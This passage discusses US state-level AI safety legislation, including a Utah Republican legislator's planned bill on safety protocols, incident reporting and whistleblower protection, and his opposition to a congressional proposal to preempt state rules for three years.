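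State legislatures face neither the 60-vote rule nor the president's veto. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and every strong state AI safety law so far has come from a state under full Democratic control. Some Republicans want state laws too. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, will bring back a bill he withdrew earlier this year. It would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Fiefia also objects to a proposal in Congress to block state rules for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI".
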